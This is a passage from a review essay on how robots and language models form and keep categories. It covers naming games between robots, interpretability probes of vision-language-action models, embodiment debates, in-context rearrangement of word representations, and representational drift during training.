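The speaker's terms cancel out of the rule, so the listener can apply it using only its own information. In the long run, the robots choose words with the same probabilities as a single robot with both sets of sensors would.

An accepted word can also change the listener's categories. After each round, the listener sorts the object again, scoring each category by multiplying how well it fits what the listener sees by how often it goes with the word. Suppose the object's appearance favours category 4 over category 5 by 0.6 to 0.4, but the word "f" goes with category 4 with a frequency of 0.1 and with category 5 with a frequency of 0.6. The scores are 0.06 and 0.24, so the listener moves the object to category 5 with probability 0.8. Two things that look different can therefore end up in one category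 because another robot gives them the same name.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the game on ten objects, including a cup, a stapler and a pair of scissors. Each agent had ten pictures of each object and could use up to 15 words and 15 categories. After 300 rounds of exchanges, the researchers measured how far the two agents agreed, on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| What the listener did | Agreement on words | Agreement on categories |
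|---|---|---|
| Rejected every word | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Accepted every word | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Followed the acceptance rule | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The evidence that the rule helps agents share words is convincing. With the rule, both agents called the bottle "c" every time, whereas listeners that accepted every word never settled on a shared vocabulary. The effect on categories is much less certain. Agreement was significantly higher with the rule (0.92) than when listeners accepted every word, but not significantly higher than the 0.89 that the agents reached without talking.

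Names also had little chance to improve the categories in this experiment. The agents were two cameras that viewed the same objects from different angles, with no sense of touch. Both used features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, so they represented the objects in similar ways that already partly reflected how people sort them. Names would help more between robots with different senses, for example if one could only see and the other could only feel.

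### Robots that inherit their categories

Many recent robots start with categories that a model has already learned from pictures and text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into movements. Engineers usually start with a model that can answer questions about pictures and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Some VLAs, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, have a separate part called the action expert that computes the movements.

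A VLA that reaches for the soup might be relying on the word "soup", the shape of the can, how a hand can grip it, or where it usually stood during training. Researchers have tried to tell these cues apart with the probes, edits and sparse autoencoders described earlier.

The models do represent what they are asked to do. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs and found that a probe on late layers could identify the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) shows that π0, an earlier model in the same series as π0.5, can also use such information. For each task, its method stores a vector taken from the model's processing of the instruction. Adding that vector back let π0 complete more than 80 percent of its tasks when the instruction was blank.

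According to Grant and colleagues, other researchers made π0.5 choose a different object by changing a few of its internal features, even when the instruction was empty. Two of the studies they describe are by teams that share members. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) used linear directions, which could also change how the robot grasped.

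Other features concern movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* compares activity inside two VLAs with the models' vectors for words, and finds directions for meanings such as speed. Strengthening these directions changed how a real robot arm moved, without further training, so some of what the models learned about words carries over into action. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that probes can often read the state of objects and the robot's actions from a VLA's activity, but don't by themselves provide a common set of features for comparing models.

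However, a model that represents an instruction may still ignore it. In simulated tasks where the scene largely indicated the goal, Grant and colleagues found that removing the instruction lowered the success rate of a model called OpenVLA-OFT only from 100 to 96 percent, while that of another model, π0.5, fell from 91 to 32 percent. Where the same scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98 to 12 percent and π0.5's from 93 to 6 percent. When the researchers instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

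The robot models π0 and π0.5 seem to depend heavily on where objects are. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which moving objects slightly made π0 fail every task and left π0.5 with a success rate of at most 38 percent. They also cite evidence that π0 associates the names of objects with where those objects stood in its training recordings.

Researchers recorded the activity in two late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and played it back while the robot attempted another. On a real arm, the robot switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. It never switched without the recording. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper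 on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements towards fixed places rather than a general idea of the task, but their playback experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They played the recording into layers close to the model's output, where we would expect to find instructions for particular movements, and it overwrote whatever the model had computed from the new scene. Without the recording, the same arm went to the object's new position, so earlier parts of the model must have located the object.

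The rest of the evidence suggests that the inherited part of these models, which handles pictures and language, represents which object or goal is wanted, while the action expert, which is trained on robot movements, represents where to go. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, probes recovered the positions of things much better from the action expert than from the picture-and-language part. In π0.5, the picture-and-language part identified the goal with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for the action expert. Editing the picture-and-language part restored the right goal without an instruction in four of the five models, and random edits of the same kind did not.

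It is much less clear whether the models sort objects by shape or by what a hand can do with them. Grant and colleagues found features for 79 concepts by comparing tasks that involved a concept with tasks that didn't. But each object usually appears in the same position in the training recordings, so a feature labelled "soup" may respond to the soup, its position or both. Features for speed or grasping don't settle the question either, because a robot can represent a grasp without grouping the objects it can grasp that way. A better test would give the robot unfamiliar objects in new positions, including some that look like a mug but have no handle and others that have a handle but look nothing like a mug.

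Training data also affects which kinds of features form. Swann and colleagues found features for simple movements and for meanings, and others that responded to particular recordings the model had memorised. Further training on a small set of recordings produced more of these recording-specific features, while larger sets produced more general ones. Training methods that protect what the model learned from pictures and text also favoured general features. The dependence on fixed places may therefore be partly a result of narrow training rather than a limit of VLAs in general.

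### Whether human-like categories require a body

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that a mind cannot exist without a body. In one argument for this, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a merry-go-round. Looking up "rattle" leads to "noise" and "shake", which lead to more words, and the system never reaches an actual rattle.

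Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, give another argument, from evolution. Animals acted long before they used symbols. An animal that repeats an action in different situations can learn what must be true beforehand, how the action can vary and what results from it, while ignoring incidental details. Taniguchi and colleagues call this knowledge a concept of the action, and suggest that symbols later built on such concepts.

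The evidence suggests that a learner doesn't need a body to sort things roughly as people do. Language models can separate furniture from clothing and weapons without having touched any of them, and networks trained only on labelled photographs predict many human judgments. A supporter of embodiment can reply that these systems learned from text and labels produced by people with bodies. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues cite the terms "sensorimotor toil" for learning from one's own senses and "symbolic theft" for borrowing meanings from words. The reply is fair, and people may have had to learn these categories through their senses first, but a machine can acquire many of them without repeating that process.

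Having a body is not enough either. Araki's robot handled every object and still needed people's words to separate shampoo from plastic bottles reliably. VLAs control real arms, yet some fail when an object moves a few centimetres. By Taniguchi and Ugur's standard, such a model has a poor concept of picking up soup, because a concept should leave out incidental details like the can's exact position. The variety of a robot's experience seems to matter, as does whether the robot uses things for their purposes as well as gripping and shaking them.

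The case for a body is stronger for the inferences that a category supports. People rarely write down how a given kind of bottle sounds when it is half full. Language models also make weaker use of bodily and emotional properties than people do. A robot with MLDA can predict an unfamiliar bottle's sound from its appearance, then shake it and correct its categories if the prediction was wrong. A model trained only on text can learn what people have written about such bottles but cannot check this against a bottle.

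## Whether a category stays the same across contexts and tasks

When a robot shakes a bottle and detects no sound, it revises its estimate of what the bottle is, but its categories can stay the same. Psychologists disagree about whether people's categories also stay the same from one use to the next.

Frank Keil described the traditional view in 1994: roughly the same mental representation is at work whenever anyone thinks about dogs. The psychologist Linda Smith quotes his description in *Emerging Ideas About Categories* and disagrees with it. She argues that people put a category together each time from what they remember, what they are attending to and what they are trying to do.

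### Categories made for the occasion

The clearest examples are what Lawrence Barsalou in 1983 called ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire. A passport, a cat and a photograph album have little in common outside that situation, and few people have grouped them before, so anyone who can name more members must be working out the category on the spot. Barsalou and Smith think something similar happens even with familiar categories like dogs.

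Part of Smith's evidence comes from experiments in which Paul Quinn showed infants pictures of cats one after another and recorded how they looked at them. The infants' looking came to reflect a category of cats, but Smith reports that this category came from memories of the pictures they had just seen, not from knowledge they already had. As children grow, long-term memory contributes more, and their decisions vary less with the particular pictures and the setting.

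An infant's looking depends on the picture in view, the cats the infant has seen in the last few minutes, and all the cats and dogs the infant has ever seen. Each look also adds to the memories that affect the next one. Smith concludes that a theory of categories has to cover seconds, minutes, days and years together, because what happens on each timescale affects what happens on the others.

Quinn's results show that a category can form within one session, but not that an adult who has known dogs for decades rebuilds the category every time. They do weaken a common argument for fixed representations, that adults' judgments are stable. If adults always draw on the same large store of memories, they could assemble a category afresh each time and still get nearly the same result. Keil's own later work also gives Smith some support, because it found that people understand how things work much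 less well than they believe and fill the gaps with whatever the task provides.

Smith thinks psychologists can't settle an older dispute about whether general processes such as memory, attention and similarity explain all of categorization. Some hold that people also need something special, such as theories of what makes a bird a bird. Their account includes the general processes, so it explains everything those processes explain, and no success for the general processes alone can count against it. Its supporters need only one phenomenon that general processes can't explain, and if a better model of those processes later explains it, they can propose another.

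The dispute about stability is easier to test in principle, because the two sides disagree about whether a category's representation changes across contexts. Researchers can read a language model's vectors at every word, whereas with people they mostly see judgments and have to guess at the representation behind them.

### Moving familiar words

A language model's vector for a word is different in every context, as Hu, Niu and Varma's clouds of points showed, so no concept in the model is constant in the strictest sense. The relations between concepts could still stay constant, for example whether "apple" is closer to "orange" than to "sand".

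Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), tested whether a prompt could change these relations. This Park is not the one who looked for an animal vector in Gemma. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama 3.1 8B without mentioning the grid.

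After each stretch of the walk, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 words and plotted the averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. The plot had no clear pattern after a short walk, but after a longer one the words formed a grid, with neighbours on the hidden grid next to each other. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

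To measure the change, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = the sum of |x − y|² over every pair of neighbouring words, with vectors x and y

The energy, which falls as neighbours move closer together, reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at continuing the walk with a permitted word. The model could in theory have chosen a permitted word by copying one that appeared next to an earlier occurrence of the current word. On a ring of 50 words, the chance that a given word has already appeared is 1 − (49/50)ᴸ after L words, or about 64 percent after 50 words and 98 percent after 200. The model's accuracy didn't follow this curve. It rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the change came later on larger grids.

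The researchers also tested the days of the week, whose vectors in Llama already form a ring in calendar order. When the prompt put the days on a ring in a different order, the calendar ring remained in the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still continued the walk correctly. In Smith's terms, long-term memory and recent experience both contributed, but long-term memory contributed more to the layout.

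A simpler process could produce the same plots. Each layer of a language model mixes a word's vector with the vectors of earlier words. If ten words on a ring start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the squared distance between any two is 2. Replacing each vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's vector reduces the squared distance to 0.25 between neighbours, 0.625 between words two steps apart and 0.75 between words farther apart. Plotted as before, these words form a ring, although no step in the process represents the ring as a whole.

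A layout of this kind could still influence what the model does. In a preliminary test, Park and Lee's team changed the vectors along the main directions of the plot, and this affected the model's next word. But continuing the walk is a narrow use of a new category. Someone who has worked out what to save from a fire can also use that category for other decisions, such as what to carry first.

### Whether a model can use the new arrangement

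In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, and grids and lines again appeared in the vectors. They then asked the models to use these representations.

In the first test, the models only had to name a permitted next word. They did this reliably when the walk was in their own unfinished reply, but much worse when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Yet the layout was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the second.

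The second test gave the model a walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly, getting about 40 percent right on the smaller grid. For rules that moved one place, picking any neighbour from the walk would score about 30 percent on a grid. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75 percent right on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

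In the examples of the rule, the vectors for the same words reflected the grid less well than they had during the walk, which may explain the failure. The researchers call a representation inert if it can be read from the vectors but doesn't affect the answer, and they conclude that the new layouts are largely inert outside the walk.

Four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines than the other models tested, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt described the grid, so they had trouble either working out the grid from the walk or using it afterwards. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

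A prompt can move familiar words into a new arrangement, but this alone doesn't give the model a new category. In these experiments, the arrangement was of little use for tasks other than the one that produced it.

### Inferring a category from a few examples

Models are much better at recognising a category they already know. Given a list such as "robin, heron, crow, stork", a language model makes other birds more likely as the next word. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied how models do this, using about 100 categories that ranged from birds to prime numbers and good personal qualities.

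The difficulty is that any four words have many things in common. In the account the researchers propose, the model first averages the stored vectors of the words in the list. It then multiplies the average by a fixed table of weights, A, which strengthens the features that usually matter and weakens the others.

We can illustrate this with two features, whether a word names a bird and whether its second letter is a vowel. "Robin" and "heron" are (1, 1), while "crow" and "stork" are (1, 0), so the average is (1, 0.5). If A doubles the first feature and divides the second by five, the average becomes (2, 0.1). Its dot product with "swan", or (1, 0), rises from 1 to 2, and its dot product with "table", or (0, 1), falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the list now favours birds much more clearly.

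To test the account, the researchers took the vector of the fourth word in a list and subtracted the vector that the same word has on its own. They also subtracted the average change over many lists, to remove the effect of the word's position. What remained was the effect of the other three words. They then tried to predict it from the average of the four stored vectors in three ways:

- A rotation, which can't strengthen one feature over another, would be enough if the stored vectors already gave each feature the right importance.
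- A single linear table, as in the example, would be enough if the same features usually matter.
- A nonlinear network would do better than the table if the model had to choose different features for each list.

In five models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the single table predicted much better than the rotation and about as well as the nonlinear network. It also predicted better than the rotation on categories that the researchers had not used to fit it. When the researchers averaged the changes from several lists of, say, sports and added a multiple of that average to a model's vectors, other sports became more likely and unrelated words less likely.

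This is a compromise between Keil's view and Barsalou's. The table A stays the same from one list to the next, while the model computes a vector for the category from whichever examples it receives. That vector is not very stable. Reordering the same four words changed it considerably, with a cosine of at most about 0.6 between the two versions. This sensitivity to order also limits how well any account that ignores order can do. The table's predictions of the models' next words beat those of the unweighted average in only three of the five models.

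Barsalou's ad hoc categories are the hardest case for a fixed table. Suppose the list is "robin, table, lemon, piano", where the shared feature is that the second letter is a vowel. The same A turns the average, (0.25, 1), into (0.5, 0.2), so the feature that only one word has now outweighs the one they all share. The category "things to save from a fire" could pose the same problem, since what its members share seldom matters elsewhere. The researchers did not test ad hoc categories, but they suggest that a model might need a transformation made for the occasion.

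### Concepts inferred from descriptions

In a reverse dictionary, a reader looks up a word from its description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used this task to obtain a model's vector for a concept without giving the model the word. They showed Llama 3 70B some descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, and saved the vector from which the model predicted the answer. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of everyday objects.

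The model produced exactly the right word 80 percent of the time with one example pair and 89 percent with 24 pairs. For each set of examples, the researchers then made a table of the similarity between every two concepts. The table from 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the table from one example and at 0.97 with the table from 24. The researchers conclude that the model's concepts converge on a structure that doesn't depend on context.

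In another experiment, one of the examples paired the test description with a false label, such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, such as teapots and zebras, the model increasingly gave the right word (e.g. "moon"), presumably because these examples showed that the task was to give ordinary names.

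A stable structure can still be used flexibly. Xu and Zhang's team used the same vectors to predict how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed or by size. The predictions' correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 category-scale pairs. A cheetah can therefore be extreme on one scale and average on another without any change in its vector. In LECAT's tests, however, models often failed to adjust a feature to its context.

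The claim of independence from context is too broad, because nearly all the examples paired a description with its ordinary word. The contexts therefore differed in detail but not in what words meant. In Park and Lee's experiment, the context gave words a new role, and the relations between the words changed. The two findings are compatible if a model has a strong default arrangement that most contexts bring out and an unusual context can partly override. Xu and colleagues also caution that models may not rely on these vectors when they write ordinary text.

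### Agreement across tasks

If a person has one concept of a lizard, different ways of asking about lizards should give similar answers. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing three tasks involving 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In the first, people listed features of the items and others checked which features applied. In the second, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the third, people rated the similarity of every pair of items from 1 to 7.

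The researchers turned each set of answers into a map of the 30 items. They then measured how much of the variation in one map another could account for once they had rotated and scaled them to match. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did the same tasks:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

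People's answers agreed across the three tasks, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers came from Americans years later. Suresh and Mukherjee's team suggests that people use a common core of concepts for all three tasks, and that a language model may have no such core because it computes every word's vector from the surrounding text.

The results don't fully support this explanation. GPT-3's features agreed with its choices about as well as people's choices agreed with their ratings, so most of its inconsistency came from its ratings. Those ratings accounted for only 51 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 89 percent for features. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Two models from Google's FLAN family also gave inconsistent answers, and asking models to reason step by step made only some of them more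 consistent. All of these models are now several generations old.

The human figures are also high partly because of the choice of items. Suppose two tasks each place the tools around −3 and the reptiles around 3 on a line, with a variance of 1 within each group, and the positions within the groups are unrelated between the tasks. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, of which the tasks share 9, so their correlation is 0.9 and one accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the other. People's maps did separate the two groups strongly and showed little detail within them. Different people did each task, so the results show that groups of people agree on average. They don't show whether one person's concept of a lizard stays the same from task to task, which is what Keil and Smith disagree about.

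### Different kinds of knowledge

A more recent comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built three networks of words for people and three for each of two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each set, one network linked words by free association, such as "doctor" to "hospital". Another linked each word to the words in its definition, and the third linked each word to its synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower categories.

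The researchers then tested whether they could merge any of a system's networks without losing much information about their structure. They had to keep all three networks separate for people, but could merge the association and category networks for both models. When asked for the opposite of "chair", for instance, the models tended to give an associated word such as "table", although "chair" has no opposite.

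However, the comparison was uneven because only the human associations came from ordinary participants. The "human" definitions and categories came from WordNet, whose compilers had time to check their work and could leave an entry blank. People who had to name the opposite of "chair" in an experiment might also say "table". The same problem affects a second finding, that gender stereotypes were strongest in people's associations and weaker in the definitions and categories, while the models showed no consistent pattern. Dictionary compilers have no reason to mention women when they define "nurse", even if they associate the word with women. The models' answers may also have depended on how the researchers worded their questions.

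The two studies' findings are compatible. Suresh and Mukherjee's three tasks all concern how similar things are, so a person with stable concepts should give matching answers. Abramski and colleagues compared relations that ought to differ. A dog goes with a leash by association and with a wolf by category, and someone can know both facts equally well in every context. A person's answers can therefore agree across tasks that test the same relation and still differ from one relation to another.

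Both failures could have the same cause. If a model's answers depend on which words usually occur near those in the question, rewording a question about similarity will change the answer, while a question about opposites and one about associations will often get the same answer. But the two studies tested different models, and neither showed both failures in one model. A fairer test would give the same people and the same current models all of these tasks on one set of words, and repeat each task to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

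## Whether a category stays the same as a model goes on learning

A prompt can temporarily rearrange a language model's vectors without changing its weights, whereas further training changes the weights themselves. Developers usually keep training a model long after it has learned to tell birds from mammals, first on more text and later with examples or rewards that shape its answers. Each update could change a category itself or only how the network represents it.

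### Five kinds of change

If developers go on training a model that can sort animals, at least five things about its category of birds could change:

- Which items belong to it. The model might start to call bats birds.
- Which members are typical. After training on many articles about Antarctica, the model might treat penguins as better examples of birds, without any animal joining or leaving the category.
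- The direction that encodes it. Birds might still lie apart from other animals, but along a different line.
- The neurons that carry it. A neuron in a network is a single unit. If two units add the same direction to a later vector, one can take over from the other while the direction stays the same.
- Whether the model uses it. The direction might remain while later layers stop relying on it to decide, for example, whether an animal lays eggs.

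A change in which animals belong to a category, or in how typical they are of it, alters how the model sorts animals, but the direction and neurons that represent the category can change without affecting the model's answers.

A change of direction affects anyone who uses a probe. Suppose a layer's vectors have two entries. Birds average (2, 0), other animals average (−2, 0), and individual animals scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that classifies an animal as a bird whenever the first entry of its vector is positive is right 97.7 percent of the time.

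Further training then rotates the whole layout by 60 degrees, so that birds average (1, 1.73) and other animals average (−1, −1.73). The groups are as far apart as before, but their averages on the first entry are now 1 and −1, so the old probe's accuracy falls to 84.1 percent. A new probe trained on the rotated vectors uses the direction (0.5, 0.87). The averages along that direction are again 2 and −2, so the new probe is right 97.7 percent of the time.

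The probe's drop in accuracy depends on the distance between the groups as well as on the angle of rotation. If the averages had started at 6 and −6, the old probe would still be right about 99.9 percent of the time after the same rotation. After a 90-degree rotation, it would do no better than chance, however far apart the groups were.

### Drift in brains

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where researchers found that the neurons responding to a familiar stimulus, place or action gradually change over days and weeks, even when the animal's behaviour stays the same. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, list reports of this from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from areas of the cortex that process sight, sound and smell.

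Other brain areas could get a steady signal from neurons that keep changing by combining their activity. For example, if an area adds up the activity of two neurons, and that activity goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the sum is still 1, although someone recording only one of them would think the response had appeared or vanished. Recordings from many neurons at once support a similar explanation, in which individual neurons change but the activity of the whole population keeps a simpler structure that other areas may be able to use.

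Neuroscientists have proposed several explanations for why the brain's representations change over time. Continued learning could move the brain among arrangements that work equally well, the connections between neurons could fluctuate at random, or both could happen together. Artificial networks are useful for studying these explanations because researchers can record every neuron and control how the network learns.

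### Neurons that never settle

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for writing programs. The categories were 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. Wilam generated prompts in which a construct served its programming function, and others in which the same word appeared elsewhere, for instance in a comment. The construct's carriers were the 5 percent of neurons (7,373) whose activity rose most, relative to their usual variation, when the construct served that function.

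Which neurons count as carriers depends partly on the prompts, so Wilam generated all the prompts twice. At a single checkpoint, the two versions gave sets of carriers that overlapped by 84 percent, while random sets would overlap by 5 percent. A turnover of 16 percent between two checkpoints could therefore come from the choice of prompts alone.

The 35 checkpoints covered training from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Python's grammar sometimes determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y", and Wilam could test positions like this for 16 of the constructs. The model's error in predicting these tokens had reached its lowest level by 84 billion tokens, or 4 percent of training. It then stayed flat in 20 of 24 measurements and rose in the other four.

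The carriers kept changing until the end of training, and none of the 169 constructs settled. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, turnover exceeded the chance level by 40 percentage points soon after behaviour had settled, and by 30 points near the end of training. To check that the method could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial cases of it into the data. The method detected about 99 percent of the abrupt cases and nearly all the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but no gradual ones at 1 trillion or later. The carriers could therefore have been settling gradually, which only longer training would reveal.

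Wilam also tested whether the model used these neurons. Removing a construct's current carriers raised the error more than removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference grew from 0.06 at 4 billion tokens to 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. A difference of 0.40 lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third, though this final estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.70. When Wilam removed the carriers found at 84 billion tokens from the fully trained model, the difference was only 0.14, too small to distinguish from the effect of removing random neurons. The model had therefore come to depend more on a construct's carriers as training went on, but the neurons serving as carriers had changed.

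The sets did not change at random. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 percent later returned, while only 17 percent of similar neurons outside it joined, but no earlier set ever fully re-formed. The change slowed down over time, and the sets for common constructs changed as fast as those for rare ones. If noise in training were the cause, the sets should have changed at a steady rate, and more slowly for common constructs. Wilam thinks the best explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves the network from one to another. Testing this properly would require training the same model twice with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights.

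OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line. The overlap between their carriers rose from 44 to 59 percent of the highest value the method could give, so the representation came to depend less on the particular token and more on its role. This part of the change resembles Pythia's shift from word endings to plural nouns.

Whether the set of neurons settles seems to depend on how researchers choose them. Wilam cites work by Yao and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in a Pythia model, in which the number of neurons with the most influence on the answer fell from 555 to a few dozen, and the set then stayed largely the same. The size of the set can't fully explain the difference, because Wilam's carriers kept changing even when the set contained only the top 1 percent. Wilam selected neurons by how strongly they responded to a construct, and some of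 those may contribute little to the answer. A small group of influential neurons could therefore stay the same within a much larger group that changes.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers often train a finished language model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of this training on maths problems. The training rewarded answers that were correct and in a required format.

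The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on vectors from all 13 checkpoints and then froze it, so that each latent had the same direction throughout. For each input, the autoencoder kept the 32 most active of its 12,288 latents. The researchers measured each checkpoint's overlap with the starting model by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The overlap fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716 by the end of training.

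If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.716 means they share about 83 percent of their members. Some of the turnover may also be trivial, because a tiny change in activity can swap the latents in 32nd and 33rd place.

Drift was largest in late layers. The biggest change in any latent's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Latents that grew stronger mostly responded to mathematical symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Some of the latents that weakened responded to the things and units mentioned in a problem.

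Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the starting model's vectors. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9 to 60 percent, close to the 53 percent that reinforcement learning had produced. The share of correct answers in any format rose only from 28 to 33 percent, which is within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but they mainly concern the format of an answer, and the study is less informative about everyday categories.

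A fixed dictionary also makes it hard to tell when a direction rotates, because the rotation would appear as one latent fading while another grows. The dictionary left 52 percent of the variation in the vectors unexplained at the start and 54 percent at the end, so it could have missed a good deal of drift.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), whose team shares members with Du's, tracked individual categories in *Capsule Lens* by fitting a simple shape, called a capsule, to the vectors of each category's members. A capsule has an axis that points in the members' average direction, a minimum and a maximum length, and a span, which is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the axis and any member.

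Training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, from scratch rotated the axes of its categories in all five layers checked. In the last layer, the span of the categories shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28 as their members drew together, while in earlier layers it grew. Reinforcement learning changed the categories much less. In Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about pictures, the axes rotated almost only in the last layer checked, by about 13 degrees (a cosine distance of about 0.026). In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on maths problems, most of the 18 categories barely changed, but the span of the category for minutes shrank from 0.711 to 0.594 in a late layer.

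A category's axis can change only slightly even when the part that distinguishes the category changes a lot, because all the vectors in a layer may have a large part in common. Suppose birds are at (10, 1, 0), where every animal has the 10 and only birds have the 1. If training moves birds to (10, 0, 1), the distinguishing part has turned by 90 degrees, but the cosine between the old and new axes is 100/101, or about 0.99. This is a serious problem for the Qwen2-VL result, because its capsules barely separated members from other pictures. In tests where half the pictures were members, only about 51 percent of the pictures inside a capsule were members.

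Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, avoided this problem and found a much larger rotation. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. For each layer of each model, Nabi averaged the vectors for 200 maths problems and, separately, for 200 factual questions. Subtracting one average from the other removed whatever both groups shared and gave a direction for that layer. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees.

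A probe trained on the new model still had an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen nonmember, so the two kinds of question were perfectly separable. This resembles the 60-degree example, but neither figure measures the old probe's accuracy on the new model, which might still have been high because the groups were very far apart. A classifier that used only the words in each question was right 96 percent of the time, so the direction may have encoded vocabulary or topic more than any difference between reasoning and recall.

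It isn't clear why Nabi found so much more change than the other studies. The models, training and measures all differed, and because Nabi didn't train the second model, something other than reinforcement learning may have caused part of the change. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers largely preserved the directions of the concepts studied. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, shifted several of these directions and reduced the separation along them. Larger changes in direction also tended to come with larger changes in behaviour, so these were not cases of drift in the neuroscientists' sense.

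### Learning one task after another

A network that learns several tasks in a row tends to forget the early ones, because training for a new task can change any weight that an old task depends on. Si and Qin studied whether a network can avoid forgetting without freezing its representations. They trained an image classifier on successive groups of ImageNet categories, and after each group they ran the same test pictures from the first group through the network.

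Without protection, the network learned each new task but soon forgot the old ones. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. At the strength Si and Qin used, it kept the representations almost unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training for new ones, worked best. The network stayed accurate on the first task and kept learning, but its vectors for the first task's pictures moved farther from where they started with every new task. Later layers changed faster than earlier ones. The similarities between pictures changed much less than the vectors did, and pictures from the same category stayed clustered. A fourth method, which penalizes changes in the network's outputs for old tasks, gave intermediate results.

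They found a similar pattern in a network that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks, each of which unfolded over time. With replay, its accuracy was at least 95 percent in almost every test of an earlier task. But on one of these tasks, the correlation between its activity at widely separated checkpoints fell to 0.59. Each unit's average activity was more stable than the timing of that activity.

The network with elastic weight consolidation might have learned poorly for reasons other than its frozen representations. Si and Qin therefore added to replay a penalty for moving the first task's vectors. As they strengthened the penalty, the vectors drifted less and accuracy on new tasks fell, while accuracy on the first task stayed the same. This suggests that freezing an old representation can make new learning harder. As Si and Qin point out, it doesn't prove that drift itself is useful, because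 the penalty may also prevent other changes that new tasks require.

### How to test whether a category is stable

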